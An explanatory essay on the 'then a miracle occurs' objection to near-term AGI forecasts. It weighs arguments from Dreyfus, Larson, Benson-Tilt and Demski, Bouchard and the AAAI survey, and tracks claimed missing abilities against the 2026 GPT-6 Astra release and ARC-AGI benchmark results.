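# Does artificial general intelligence need a breakthrough nobody can yet describe? The "then a miracle occurs" objection

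## What does the "then a miracle occurs" objection say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work a capable human can. Some people who run AI companies expect it within a few years, and a few think it has already arrived. The "then a miracle occurs" objection is a sceptical reply that forecasts of near-term AGI describe today's systems and AGI but don't explain how we would get from one to the other. A plainer name is the missing-step objection.

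The nickname comes from a cartoon by Sidney Harris, a prolific science cartoonist. Two men stand at a blackboard full of formulae, and the older one points to a spot where the formulae give way to the words "then a miracle occurs" (Enge, *Outline or Straight-Out Lying?*). The caption reads, "I think you should be more explicit here in Step 2." Smith, in *Humor in science enjoyed*, an undated column from Utah State University, wrote that the cartoon had been reprinted about 100 times and had also appeared on T-shirts and book covers. The evidence for the cartoon's date is thin. In *Mathematics cartoon*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a poster repeats a Flickr caption that credits *American Scientist*, 1977.

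According to Smith, Harris claimed to know nothing about science and took the formulae from an encyclopedia, altering them a little. The joke works anyway because anyone can see that one line on the board is different in kind from the rest. Some AGI forecasts have the same structure. They start with test scores and the size of the latest training run, end with a machine that does a scientist's job, and connect the two with a step that amounts to "progress continues".

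Unlike a proof, a forecast can still be good when a step is missing. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without a theory of gravity. But they had a long record of earlier eclipses to work from, and no such record exists for AGI.

### How current systems work

The systems in dispute are large neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a program sets the parameters by having the network predict the next word (or piece of a word) in passage after passage. If the network gave the true next word a probability of *p*, its error on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.2 if *p* was 0.8 and about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of words,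 the network can write fluently on almost any subject.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whose views appear in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that predicting the next word is unusual for a seemingly narrow task, because doing it well requires learning grammar and a good deal about the world.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training program makes the better ones more likely. When a computer can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, this can be done on a huge scale without human graders. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when there is no answer key, such as when deciding which scientific question is worth a year of work.

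A model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it, so whatever it works out in one session is lost unless other software stores it. That surrounding software, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what it remembers and what it can do, such as search the web, run code or keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the foundation's test of unfamiliar puzzle games. With the plain one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored at best 62.7% with the plain harness and 99.9% with the other. So it matters whether "the system" means the network alone or the network with its memory aids.

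Scaling means using broadly the same method with more parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model). An OpenAI vice president quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, said Astra's training run was the company's largest "by far" and its first pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) at its Texas site. But Astra involved more than scaling. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training for the first time.

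That mixture makes "breakthrough" ambiguous. Here it means a new idea about how to build AI that nobody could have reached by enlarging or tuning existing methods. People could reasonably disagree about which of OpenAI's changes would count.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. AGI requires at least one ability that today's systems lack.
2. Nobody has explained how to get from today's systems to one that has this ability.
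3. Without such an explanation, nobody has good grounds for expecting the ability by any particular near date.
4. So confident forecasts of near-term AGI lack good grounds.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 1 depends on what AGI means, and some people deny it outright. People who believe in scaling mostly dispute premise 2, because they think "more of the same" is the explanation. Premise 3 probably gets the least attention and may be the weakest. It fails if a good enough track record can substitute for a mechanism, as it did in predicting eclipses.

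The objection is about the grounds for predicting AGI, so it would still have been fair when made even if AGI arrived next spring. The New York Times summarised the sceptics' view in May 2025, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. It said that many scientists think AGI needs a new idea, which "could arrive tomorrow", but that the industry would then need years to develop it. That estimate of years is also a forecast, and it is hard to see how anybody could know it if nobody can describe the idea.

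### No recipe, a missing ability, or a dead end

People who press this objection often run together claims of very different strength.

The mildest version of the objection is that nobody has written down how to build AGI the way an engineer could for a longer bridge. Plenty of optimists would grant this. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI soon but comes close to granting it in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika. He says that researchers do not fully understand how the best human scientists come up with the right question. He calls it an open empirical question whether scaling alone will reach AGI, and would not be surprised if the field still needed a small number of breakthroughs on the scale of deep reinforcement learning or the transformer, the network design behind today's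 language models.

A more specific complaint is that current systems lack some named ability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning (keeping and building on what a system learns during use, without a new training run), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The post adds that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is a very strong claim to make about all six. In the interview, Hassabis lists creativity, consistency, memory, reasoning and continual learning. Anyone can check such lists against each new system. But a missing ability is an objection to a forecast only if nobody knows how to supply it in time.

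Another claim is that current methods are a dead end because they cannot produce general intelligence at any scale that anyone could afford. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Times that the technology the industry is building "is not sufficient to get there". *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn slowly and inefficiently, and that enlarging them will not change that. A method might also work in principle but be too expensive to use. For example, if each halving of an error rate took ten times the compute, going from 8% to 1% would take a thousand times as much.

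These claims need different evidence. A long list of today's failures supports the missing-ability claim but does little to support the dead-end claim, since a larger model may not fail in the same places. To show that current methods are a dead end, a sceptic needs evidence about how they respond to more compute and data, or an argument from how they work. The no-recipe claim can be true even if the dead-end claim is false. If enlarging the networks turns out to be enough, engineers will have built AGI without being able to say beforehand why it would work.

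None of this makes AGI impossible. Hassabis points out that the human brain shows general intelligence can exist, and a sceptic about the missing step can agree. Even the forum post on scaling doesn't rule out AGI before the end of 2032, though it puts the chance at well under 1 in 1,000. Even if current methods are a dead end, that alone wouldn't justify a figure so low, because someone could still find other methods by then. The author would also have to be almost certain that nobody will.

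Hanna and Bender (2025) argue instead, in *The Myth of AGI*, that the term has no precise meaning and mostly serves the interests of whoever is using it. If they are right, the missing-step objection fails along with the forecasts, because nobody can say that a step towards AGI is missing if AGI is undefined.

### Whose AGI?

Definitions of AGI vary, and the objection's force varies with them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition concerns only output, so it doesn't matter how the system learned the work or whether it thinks like a person, and the word "most" allows for glaring gaps. (Forlini paraphrases the definition as *all* economically valuable work, which is a far higher bar.) Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI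 says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a system could start or stop meeting the definition without changing at all.

Hassabis requires AGI to have "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" and to show them consistently. A system that solves Olympiad problems but fails at elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question would not qualify. He also requires real invention, and proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives a different version of the test, with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. A system could take over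 most paid office work and still fail either version.

ARC Prize sets another standard, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This emphasizes sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs. Agüera y Arcas sets a much lower standard. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with language models, which were clumsy but could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Premise 1 has been false for years by their standard, but it is true by Hassabis's, in which case the argument depends on premise 2.

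This makes it easy for both camps to cheat. A forecaster can defend a near date with the economic definition and then describe the consequences of a machine that out-thinks Einstein, while a sceptic can demand more each time a system meets the standard. Musser thinks the field used to revise the distinction between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

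### September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI did not declare that it had reached AGI. Asked whether it was formally doing so, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in an exchange that Siegler (2026) quotes with some amusement in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

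Others were unconvinced, for reasons that are not all consistent. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures would count heavily against Astra under Hassabis's definition but hardly at all under OpenAI's, since few employers pay for those tasks. Johnson complained that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict. ARC Prize, whose puzzle games Astra had nearly finished, praised the result but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a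 creative spark.

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) usefully distinguishes Brockman's claim from OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. Brockman was making a historical claim about how people will one day look back on this moment, which no test result can settle now. The charter definition is more specific, but meeting it requires evidence about most of the work people do for pay, which benchmarks and demonstrations of a model filling in forms do not yet provide.

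Google DeepMind still placed AGI in the near future. Two weeks after Astra's release, the company described it as close, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. According to 程, Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away, after saying three to five years at the start of the year and five to ten before that.

Forlini reports that Brockman had expected AGI to come in one big moment but found that it came in bits and pieces. If AGI does develop that way, there may never be a single missing step like the one in the cartoon. A sceptic can reply that small advances can also stop short of AGI, and that somebody still has to explain why these ones won't.

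## What is the strongest case that the key step is unexplained?

People made this complaint long before language models existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, AI researchers tried to write down the rules and facts that they thought made up intelligence, and their early programs proved simple theorems and solved puzzles. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent much of his career criticising AI, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake in the optimism that followed (*A History of First Step Fallacies*, 2012). Researchers had treated their first step as though it guaranteed a successful last one. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon.

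Dreyfus concludes that limited early success is no valid basis for predicting ultimate success, which is a little too strong. Suppose two in ten research programmes reach their goal, and that those two always succeed early, as do half of the other eight. Six programmes then succeed early, and two of those six reach their goal, so seeing an early success should raise your estimate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3. In Dreyfus's example of climbing a hill to reach the sky, early success shouldn't change your estimate at all, because every hill takes you upwards though none reaches the sky. To judge any AI result, we therefore need to ask how often a dead end would have produced it too.

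Dreyfus also had a philosophical reason to expect failure. He thought human know-how doesn't consist of rules, so nobody could capture it by writing rules down. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", distinguished the empirical parts of Dreyfus's theses from the a priori ones. Dreyfus's empirical prediction that the AI of his day would stall held up well. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had made researchers overconfident, and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, could present the book as "a view of a bygone period of history". But his philosophical argument was about hand-written rules, and language models get their abilities from training. Anyone who wants to use Dreyfus against them needs a new reason to think their progress will stop short of general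 intelligence.

Erik Larson makes this case in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from premises, and induction generalises from cases. Abduction is guessing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, as when you find the kitchen floor wet and suspect the dishwasher. The wet floor has endless possible explanations, and you can't tell from the puddle which are worth considering, yet people usually come up with a few good ones. Larson argues that general intelligence needs abduction, while machine learning is a form of induction. He also argues that more induction won't produce abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction directly.

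The last of those claims matters less than it seems to, because nobody knows how to program good English prose either, and training produced it anyway. So Larson has to rely on the claim that a system trained by induction can only do induction. That confuses how a system came about with what it can do, since natural selection produced people who form hypotheses even though it forms none itself.

Then again, evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

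### What justifies the induction?

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written argument between Tsvi Benson-Tilt and Abram Demski published in July 2025, is probably the most careful statement of the missing-step objection. Both men think AI could kill everyone, so Benson-Tilt isn't dismissing AI as hype. They were discussing a system well beyond most definitions of AGI, one that can improve itself without limit and do almost anything better than people can. Demski began by giving it roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 and 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilt put the chance by 2030 at around 0.5% to 1%.

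Benson-Tilt complains that people who expect AGI soon seldom spell out their reasoning, so he tries to do it for them. In his reconstruction, they accept that AI systems may still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but they expect the labs' research to fix that soon because the range of tasks AI can manage keeps growing. This argument needs an unstated premise to connect the growing range to the novel tasks. The premise could be that AI's successes have been getting gradually more creative and will continue to, that uncreative AI is enough to help human researchers build creative AI, or that current systems are already fully creative. He asks "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" about the idea that the trend will simply continue.

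His analogy is a horse-drawn carriage. The number of horses pulling it has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and somebody concludes that it will soon tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but that took engines, which nobody could have invented from experience with horses alone. He likewise expects AI to keep improving, but expects this to require strange new ideas. A smooth trend can span several changes of technology, so the trend alone doesn't show that the present technology can continue it.

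Demski had seen the gap between familiar and novel tasks himself. He could discuss category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, with a language model and find no fault in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible argument with a step that assumed the conclusion. This was in mid-2025, and he hadn't yet tried the category theory on a reasoning model, so his experience is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. It does show that people can misjudge how much understanding a good performance required.

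When a model does something impressive, people rightly raise their estimate of how intelligent it is. They should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task needed, but often they don't. Benson-Tilt calls this the "missing update". *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives a good example from personal experience, an earlier belief that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, would mean AGI had arrived. Models then did very well on the SAT while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. "Crystallized" intelligence here means stored knowledge and skill, as opposed to "fluid" intelligence, which handles unfamiliar problems. The post treats the two as continuous and says the evidence on how fluid the models are is mixed.

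So far this only shows that the optimists have skipped a step. To argue that the step is big, Benson-Tilt needs a view about what minds require. He thinks general intelligence probably takes several algorithmic ideas about how to learn and think, and that computers don't contain them by default, just as a heap of steel isn't a bridge. Such ideas evolved through genetic changes that spread according to how well the whole animal survived and reproduced, so a change could spread even if it helped only after twenty years of brain development. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so they should be good at finding ideas that help quickly and bad at finding the others. He sees no strong evidence that they already have most of what they need. He concludes that nobody knows much about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, so people should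 spread their probability over a long period.

He doubts that a network could pick up the missing ideas from everything people have written, because people don't write them down. A mathematician publishes the proof and leaves out the hundreds of false starts, half-formed combinations and hunches that led to it. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but even they could report only a small part of it. A model is therefore trained on the results without the process that produced them.

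Demski objects that the steel comparison proves too much, because the same reasoning would imply that bridges are always a long way off, which is false when people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilt accepts this, but says that to predict a bridge within a few years you would still need to know what the first bridge requires and how much of that people have worked out. This seems right, and it is the best version of the objection. Effort makes success more likely, so a forecaster has good reason to expect progress, but much less reason to expect it by 2030.

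### Two changes of method

Demski first argued that models' writing had improved from roughly primary-school level in 2018 to undergraduate level in 2023 and graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilt answered that stopping there would not be a coincidence, since the models learn from human-written text. Demski agreed that this refuted the argument as he had stated it.

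His better argument is that the labs change their method when it reaches a limit. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written about in large quantities. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings. This raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is higher because judging a proof or a poem is easier than writing one. Reasoning models followed in September 2024. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their limit can be far above human ability as long as something can check the result.

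This at least partly answers the question about induction. Demski is extrapolating from researchers' record of finding a new method when the old one falters, not from a line on a chart. Neither change required a theory of intelligence first. But two cases are few to extrapolate from, and both changes improved performance on things that people could score. If creativity in Benson-Tilt's sense is hard to score, the first two changes are weak evidence that a third would supply it.

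Demski and Benson-Tilt also argued about how much data language models need. Demski had once thought that the models were inherently far less efficient learners than people. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a person learns from, changed his mind. By adjusting the design and going over the data more times, entrants got to roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Benson-Tilt asked, in effect, whether that meant the models did much worse. Demski answered that nobody should expect a small academic project to do better, and that even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach if these networks couldn't represent concepts the way people do. The BabyLM results are evidence against an absolute barrier, but they don't show that a bigger effort would close the rest of the gap.

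### Unlimited retries

In an earlier live debate between the two, an audience member called Mateusz compared the discussion to whack-a-mole, with the sceptic naming a shortcoming, the optimist suggesting a fix, and the sceptic then naming another. He argued that after a few rounds you should expect shortcomings nobody has named yet, so a forecast that AGI is near requires a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with all of them in advance.

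Demski thinks this is a good argument about AI safety but a bad one about AI capabilities. If a superintelligent system is unsafe in a way nobody foresaw, people may not get a chance to correct the mistake. When a training method fails to make a model smarter, researchers can try another, so they have what he calls "infinite retries".

I think this is the most damaging reply to the strong form of the objection, because it changes what the optimist has to explain.

 

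He no longer has to say which ideas are missing, only that people are searching for them in a way that tends to work.

But a retry helps only if you can tell that the last attempt failed. Benson-Tilt points out that benchmarks favour short tasks with a clear result and a familiar format, because those are easy to score. Developers could beat one benchmark after another without making progress on an ability that shows up only over months of original work. Demski expected developers to keep beating tests such as ARC Prize's, and GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC Prize's puzzle games fits that expectation. Benson-Tilt could reply that the result is one more beaten benchmark and doesn't show progress towards longer original work.

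Demski thinks the labs have changed method about once every two years. He infers that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) can happen before 2030 only if one or two more changes are enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or if scaling alone produces them before the money runs out around 2028. He says he is "not sure" this is plausible and lowers his estimate to about 30%.

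Demski had also said that if the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger, he would put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10%. So most of even his reduced estimate depends on ideas he couldn't describe, and he is unusually open about this missing step. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search for those ideas, but Benson-Tilt doubts that this would more than double the pace of the research that matters.

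### One in a thousand

In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard goes much further, putting the odds of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard adds that the honest figure might be below 1 in 10,000, and says the only reason for giving the higher number was an urge to stay closer to other people's predictions.

The general objection is that accounts of a short path to AGI assume solutions to problems that researchers have worked on for years without success, such as learning from video. Bouchard argues that if you may assume away the sub-problems, you may as well assume away the whole problem and pick whatever year you like. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that depend on several such solutions. A 2029 scenario that requires six unsolved problems to be solved on schedule is much less likely than it seems when you read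 it one step at a time.

How much less likely depends on how the problems are related. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* listed six, though AI systems have since made progress on several of the abilities sceptics said they lacked. If each problem has a 1 in 3 chance of being solved in time, and the problems are independent, the chance of solving all six is 1 in 729, which is close to Bouchard's figure. But data efficiency, generalization and continual learning look like aspects of one problem, learning well from little experience. If the six are really two independent problems, the same odds give 1 in 9. Bouchard doesn't do either calculation, and the post gives no reason to prefer the first to the second.

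Elsewhere in the same post, Bouchard says that someone might find the necessary knowledge soon, or that it might take much longer than 100 years: "Who knows?" That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with odds of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 1 in 1,000 over seven years would mean waiting nearly 5,000 years for an even chance of seeing it.

Bouchard (2025) would presumably say that the chance isn't the same every year, because a new idea needs time to mature. The October post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* argues that even if someone found the successor to language models soon, it almost certainly wouldn't get from conception to working AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that in 2018 it would have seemed extremely unlikely that an approach known from a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and do well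 on Olympiad mathematics, yet it happened. Bouchard answered that seven years of language models had not produced AGI, and that even optimists expected it to take another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen.

The commenter, who also doesn't expect language models to become AGI, thought Bouchard's reply showed only that a longer path was quite possible. To call a seven-year path extremely unlikely, Bouchard had to show that its chance was below about 10%. The commenter was right, and a figure of 1 in 1,000 needs far more support than 10% does.

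### What did the AAAI survey ask?

Bouchard also appeals to expert opinion, saying that around three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI. The number comes from a community survey in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

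That wording is broader than Bouchard's, since "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* says instead that the researchers doubted more computing power and data would be enough. Respondents may have read the survey either way. Someone who counts a new kind of reinforcement learning as a current approach would be rejecting much more than someone who doesn't.

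The survey drew 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the reasoning questions, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). AAAI warns about self-selection in the embodied AI results, and the same caution applies to AGI. If only 31% had answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure would be based on about 147 people. The margin of error would then be about seven percentage points, still small enough to rule out a fluke of sampling. The bigger worry is that people who volunteer opinions about AGI may differ from those who skip the topic.

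Even if the figure is right for the whole field, it doesn't show when researchers expected AGI. A researcher who expected it in 2028, after one more good idea, should have answered "unlikely". Demski's view was close to this. He gave scaling alone at most a 10% chance by 2030, while his overall estimate was around 50% or 60%. So the survey is decent evidence that in early 2025 most of these researchers thought something was missing, but it is poor evidence that they thought it was far away.

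Other parts of the report give some idea of what they had in mind, but not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic that Dreyfus attacked. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel named planning, memory and continual learning among the weak points. Yet the chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for an agent that matches people across a broad range of tasks in the physical world, and reports no intrinsic obstacle so far.

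### Who has to explain what?

The lack of an explanation for how to build artificial general intelligence is evidence that it is far off when somebody could probably give that explanation if it were close. An engineer who is a year from opening a bridge can show you the load calculations, so missing calculations would be strong evidence that the opening is further away. A missing explanation is much weaker evidence in AI research, because developers often learn what a method can do by trying it at scale, and a company that knew the next step would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

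So the silence should make a forecaster less confident, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off. Benson-Tilt comes close to saying this. He told Demski that he would still disagree with a 15% chance by 2030 but wouldn't find it so strange, whereas he couldn't understand how anybody got to 60%. Anyone who offers a confident number, including Bouchard, bears the burden of proof.

The barrier Benson-Tilt describes is about as unexplained as the step he complains about. He doesn't make clear which algorithmic ideas are missing, and he has no way of counting them. The number matters because, at one new idea every two years, two would take four years and ten would take twenty. When Demski said he didn't know where this big, hard thing was coming from, Benson-Tilt answered that "fundamentally it's priors". He also calls his own descriptions of creative thought "speculative hints". Demski suspects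 a god-of-the-gaps argument, in which "creativity" ends up meaning whatever AI hasn't done yet.

One of their disagreements shows how easily that can happen. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. That looks like a small case of guessing the hidden cause of some observations, which Larson said nobody could program. Benson-Tilt thought it showed only that a model can attach a label to ideas it already has. That may be so, but the same could be said of much human insight.

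A sceptic can reasonably doubt a forecast without describing the obstacle, since a machine missing one essential part doesn't work, whichever part it is. But that argument alone doesn't justify a figure like 1%. To his credit, Benson-Tilt did say what would prove him wrong. He predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones, or match the models of 2025 using 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. A model that proves an old conjecture with existing concepts wouldn't settle the mathematical prediction. In the comments he added that a big enough gain in data efficiency would shorten his timelines somewhat, and that a model creating interesting new concepts would shorten them a lot.

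## Which abilities were said to be missing, and what became of the lists?

Benson-Tilt couldn't name the missing ideas, but other people have named missing abilities, and enough has happened since to check their lists.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave such a list in *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an undated getAbstract interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He said human-level AI still needed to understand language more than superficially, direct its own thinking towards whatever is useful, learn concepts and theories cumulatively, and plan over long time scales. He thought planning mattered most. Driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about small movements, and people cope by thinking at dozens of levels, from turning the wheel slightly to carrying out a week-long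 project.

Hassabis expected fewer gaps. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He suggested continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning and more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take in at once). In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concentrated on a single ability, learning on the job.

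Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has the more basic complaint that language models are a dead end. He wants machines to learn how the physical world works, largely from video. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he disagreed. He is sure that large models trained on broad data will be a key component of AGI, and doubts only whether they will be all of it.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is approximate and needs constant correction. They want agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people, and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them.

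Few of these abilities have an agreed test, so marking the lists takes some judgement.

| Author | Date | Missing ability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | About 2019 | Real understanding of language | Largely met in use, though people dispute whether it is "real" |
| Stuart Russell | About 2019 | Directing its own thinking | Largely met on problems with a clear goal |
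| Stuart Russell | About 2019 | Cumulative learning | Partly met within a task, with the help of memory software |
| Stuart Russell | About 2019 | Planning over long time scales | Partly met; plans lasting months or years remain unproven |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Hierarchical planning | Partly met, as above |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Continual learning | Open, with useful workarounds |
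| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Learning from video | Partly met; models generate short realistic scenes |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Data efficiency | Open for training, much improved within a task |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Generalization | Large gains on unfamiliar puzzle games |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2023 or later | Reliability | Better, but still poor on some tests |
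| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Learning on the job | Open, with useful workarounds |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Memory and efficient use of context | Large gains from saving and condensing past work |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Original conjectures and theories | Open, although AI has proved famous conjectures |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Physical skill | Open |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | A model of the physical world learned from more than text | Open |

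Whether a model is judged reliable can depend heavily on the test. According to The Next Web, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) as 4.2%, on an internal benchmark it barely described. On a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. Both 4.2% and 51% can be right because the tests differ, but a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised would need to know which test resembles its own work.

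### Unfamiliar games

Sceptics have often said that language models can only recombine what was in their training data. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, designed a series of tests to check this. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), the best score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and then o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7% that December.

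Some later success on these grids may have come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's code for turning numbers into colours without being given it. The model's training data had probably contained plenty of ARC puzzles. The paper also describes how a developer could go further by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking its answers automatically and training it on the reasoning that worked.

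The third version, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. To check that two games differed, they tested whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. They also ran players that moved at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck alone wouldn't beat the later levels.

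The scoring is harsh. The Decoder explains that the human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and that the score squares a model's efficiency relative to that baseline. If the baseline player needed 10 moves and a model needed 20, the model would get (10/20)² = 25% for that level. Only moves count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. A model can therefore finish levels and still score low because it used too many moves, and an ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

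At launch, the best model scored 0.37%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The score was still low enough to puzzle OpenAI, because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize had already analyzed earlier failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. That analysis prompted OpenAI to study Sol's attempts the same way.

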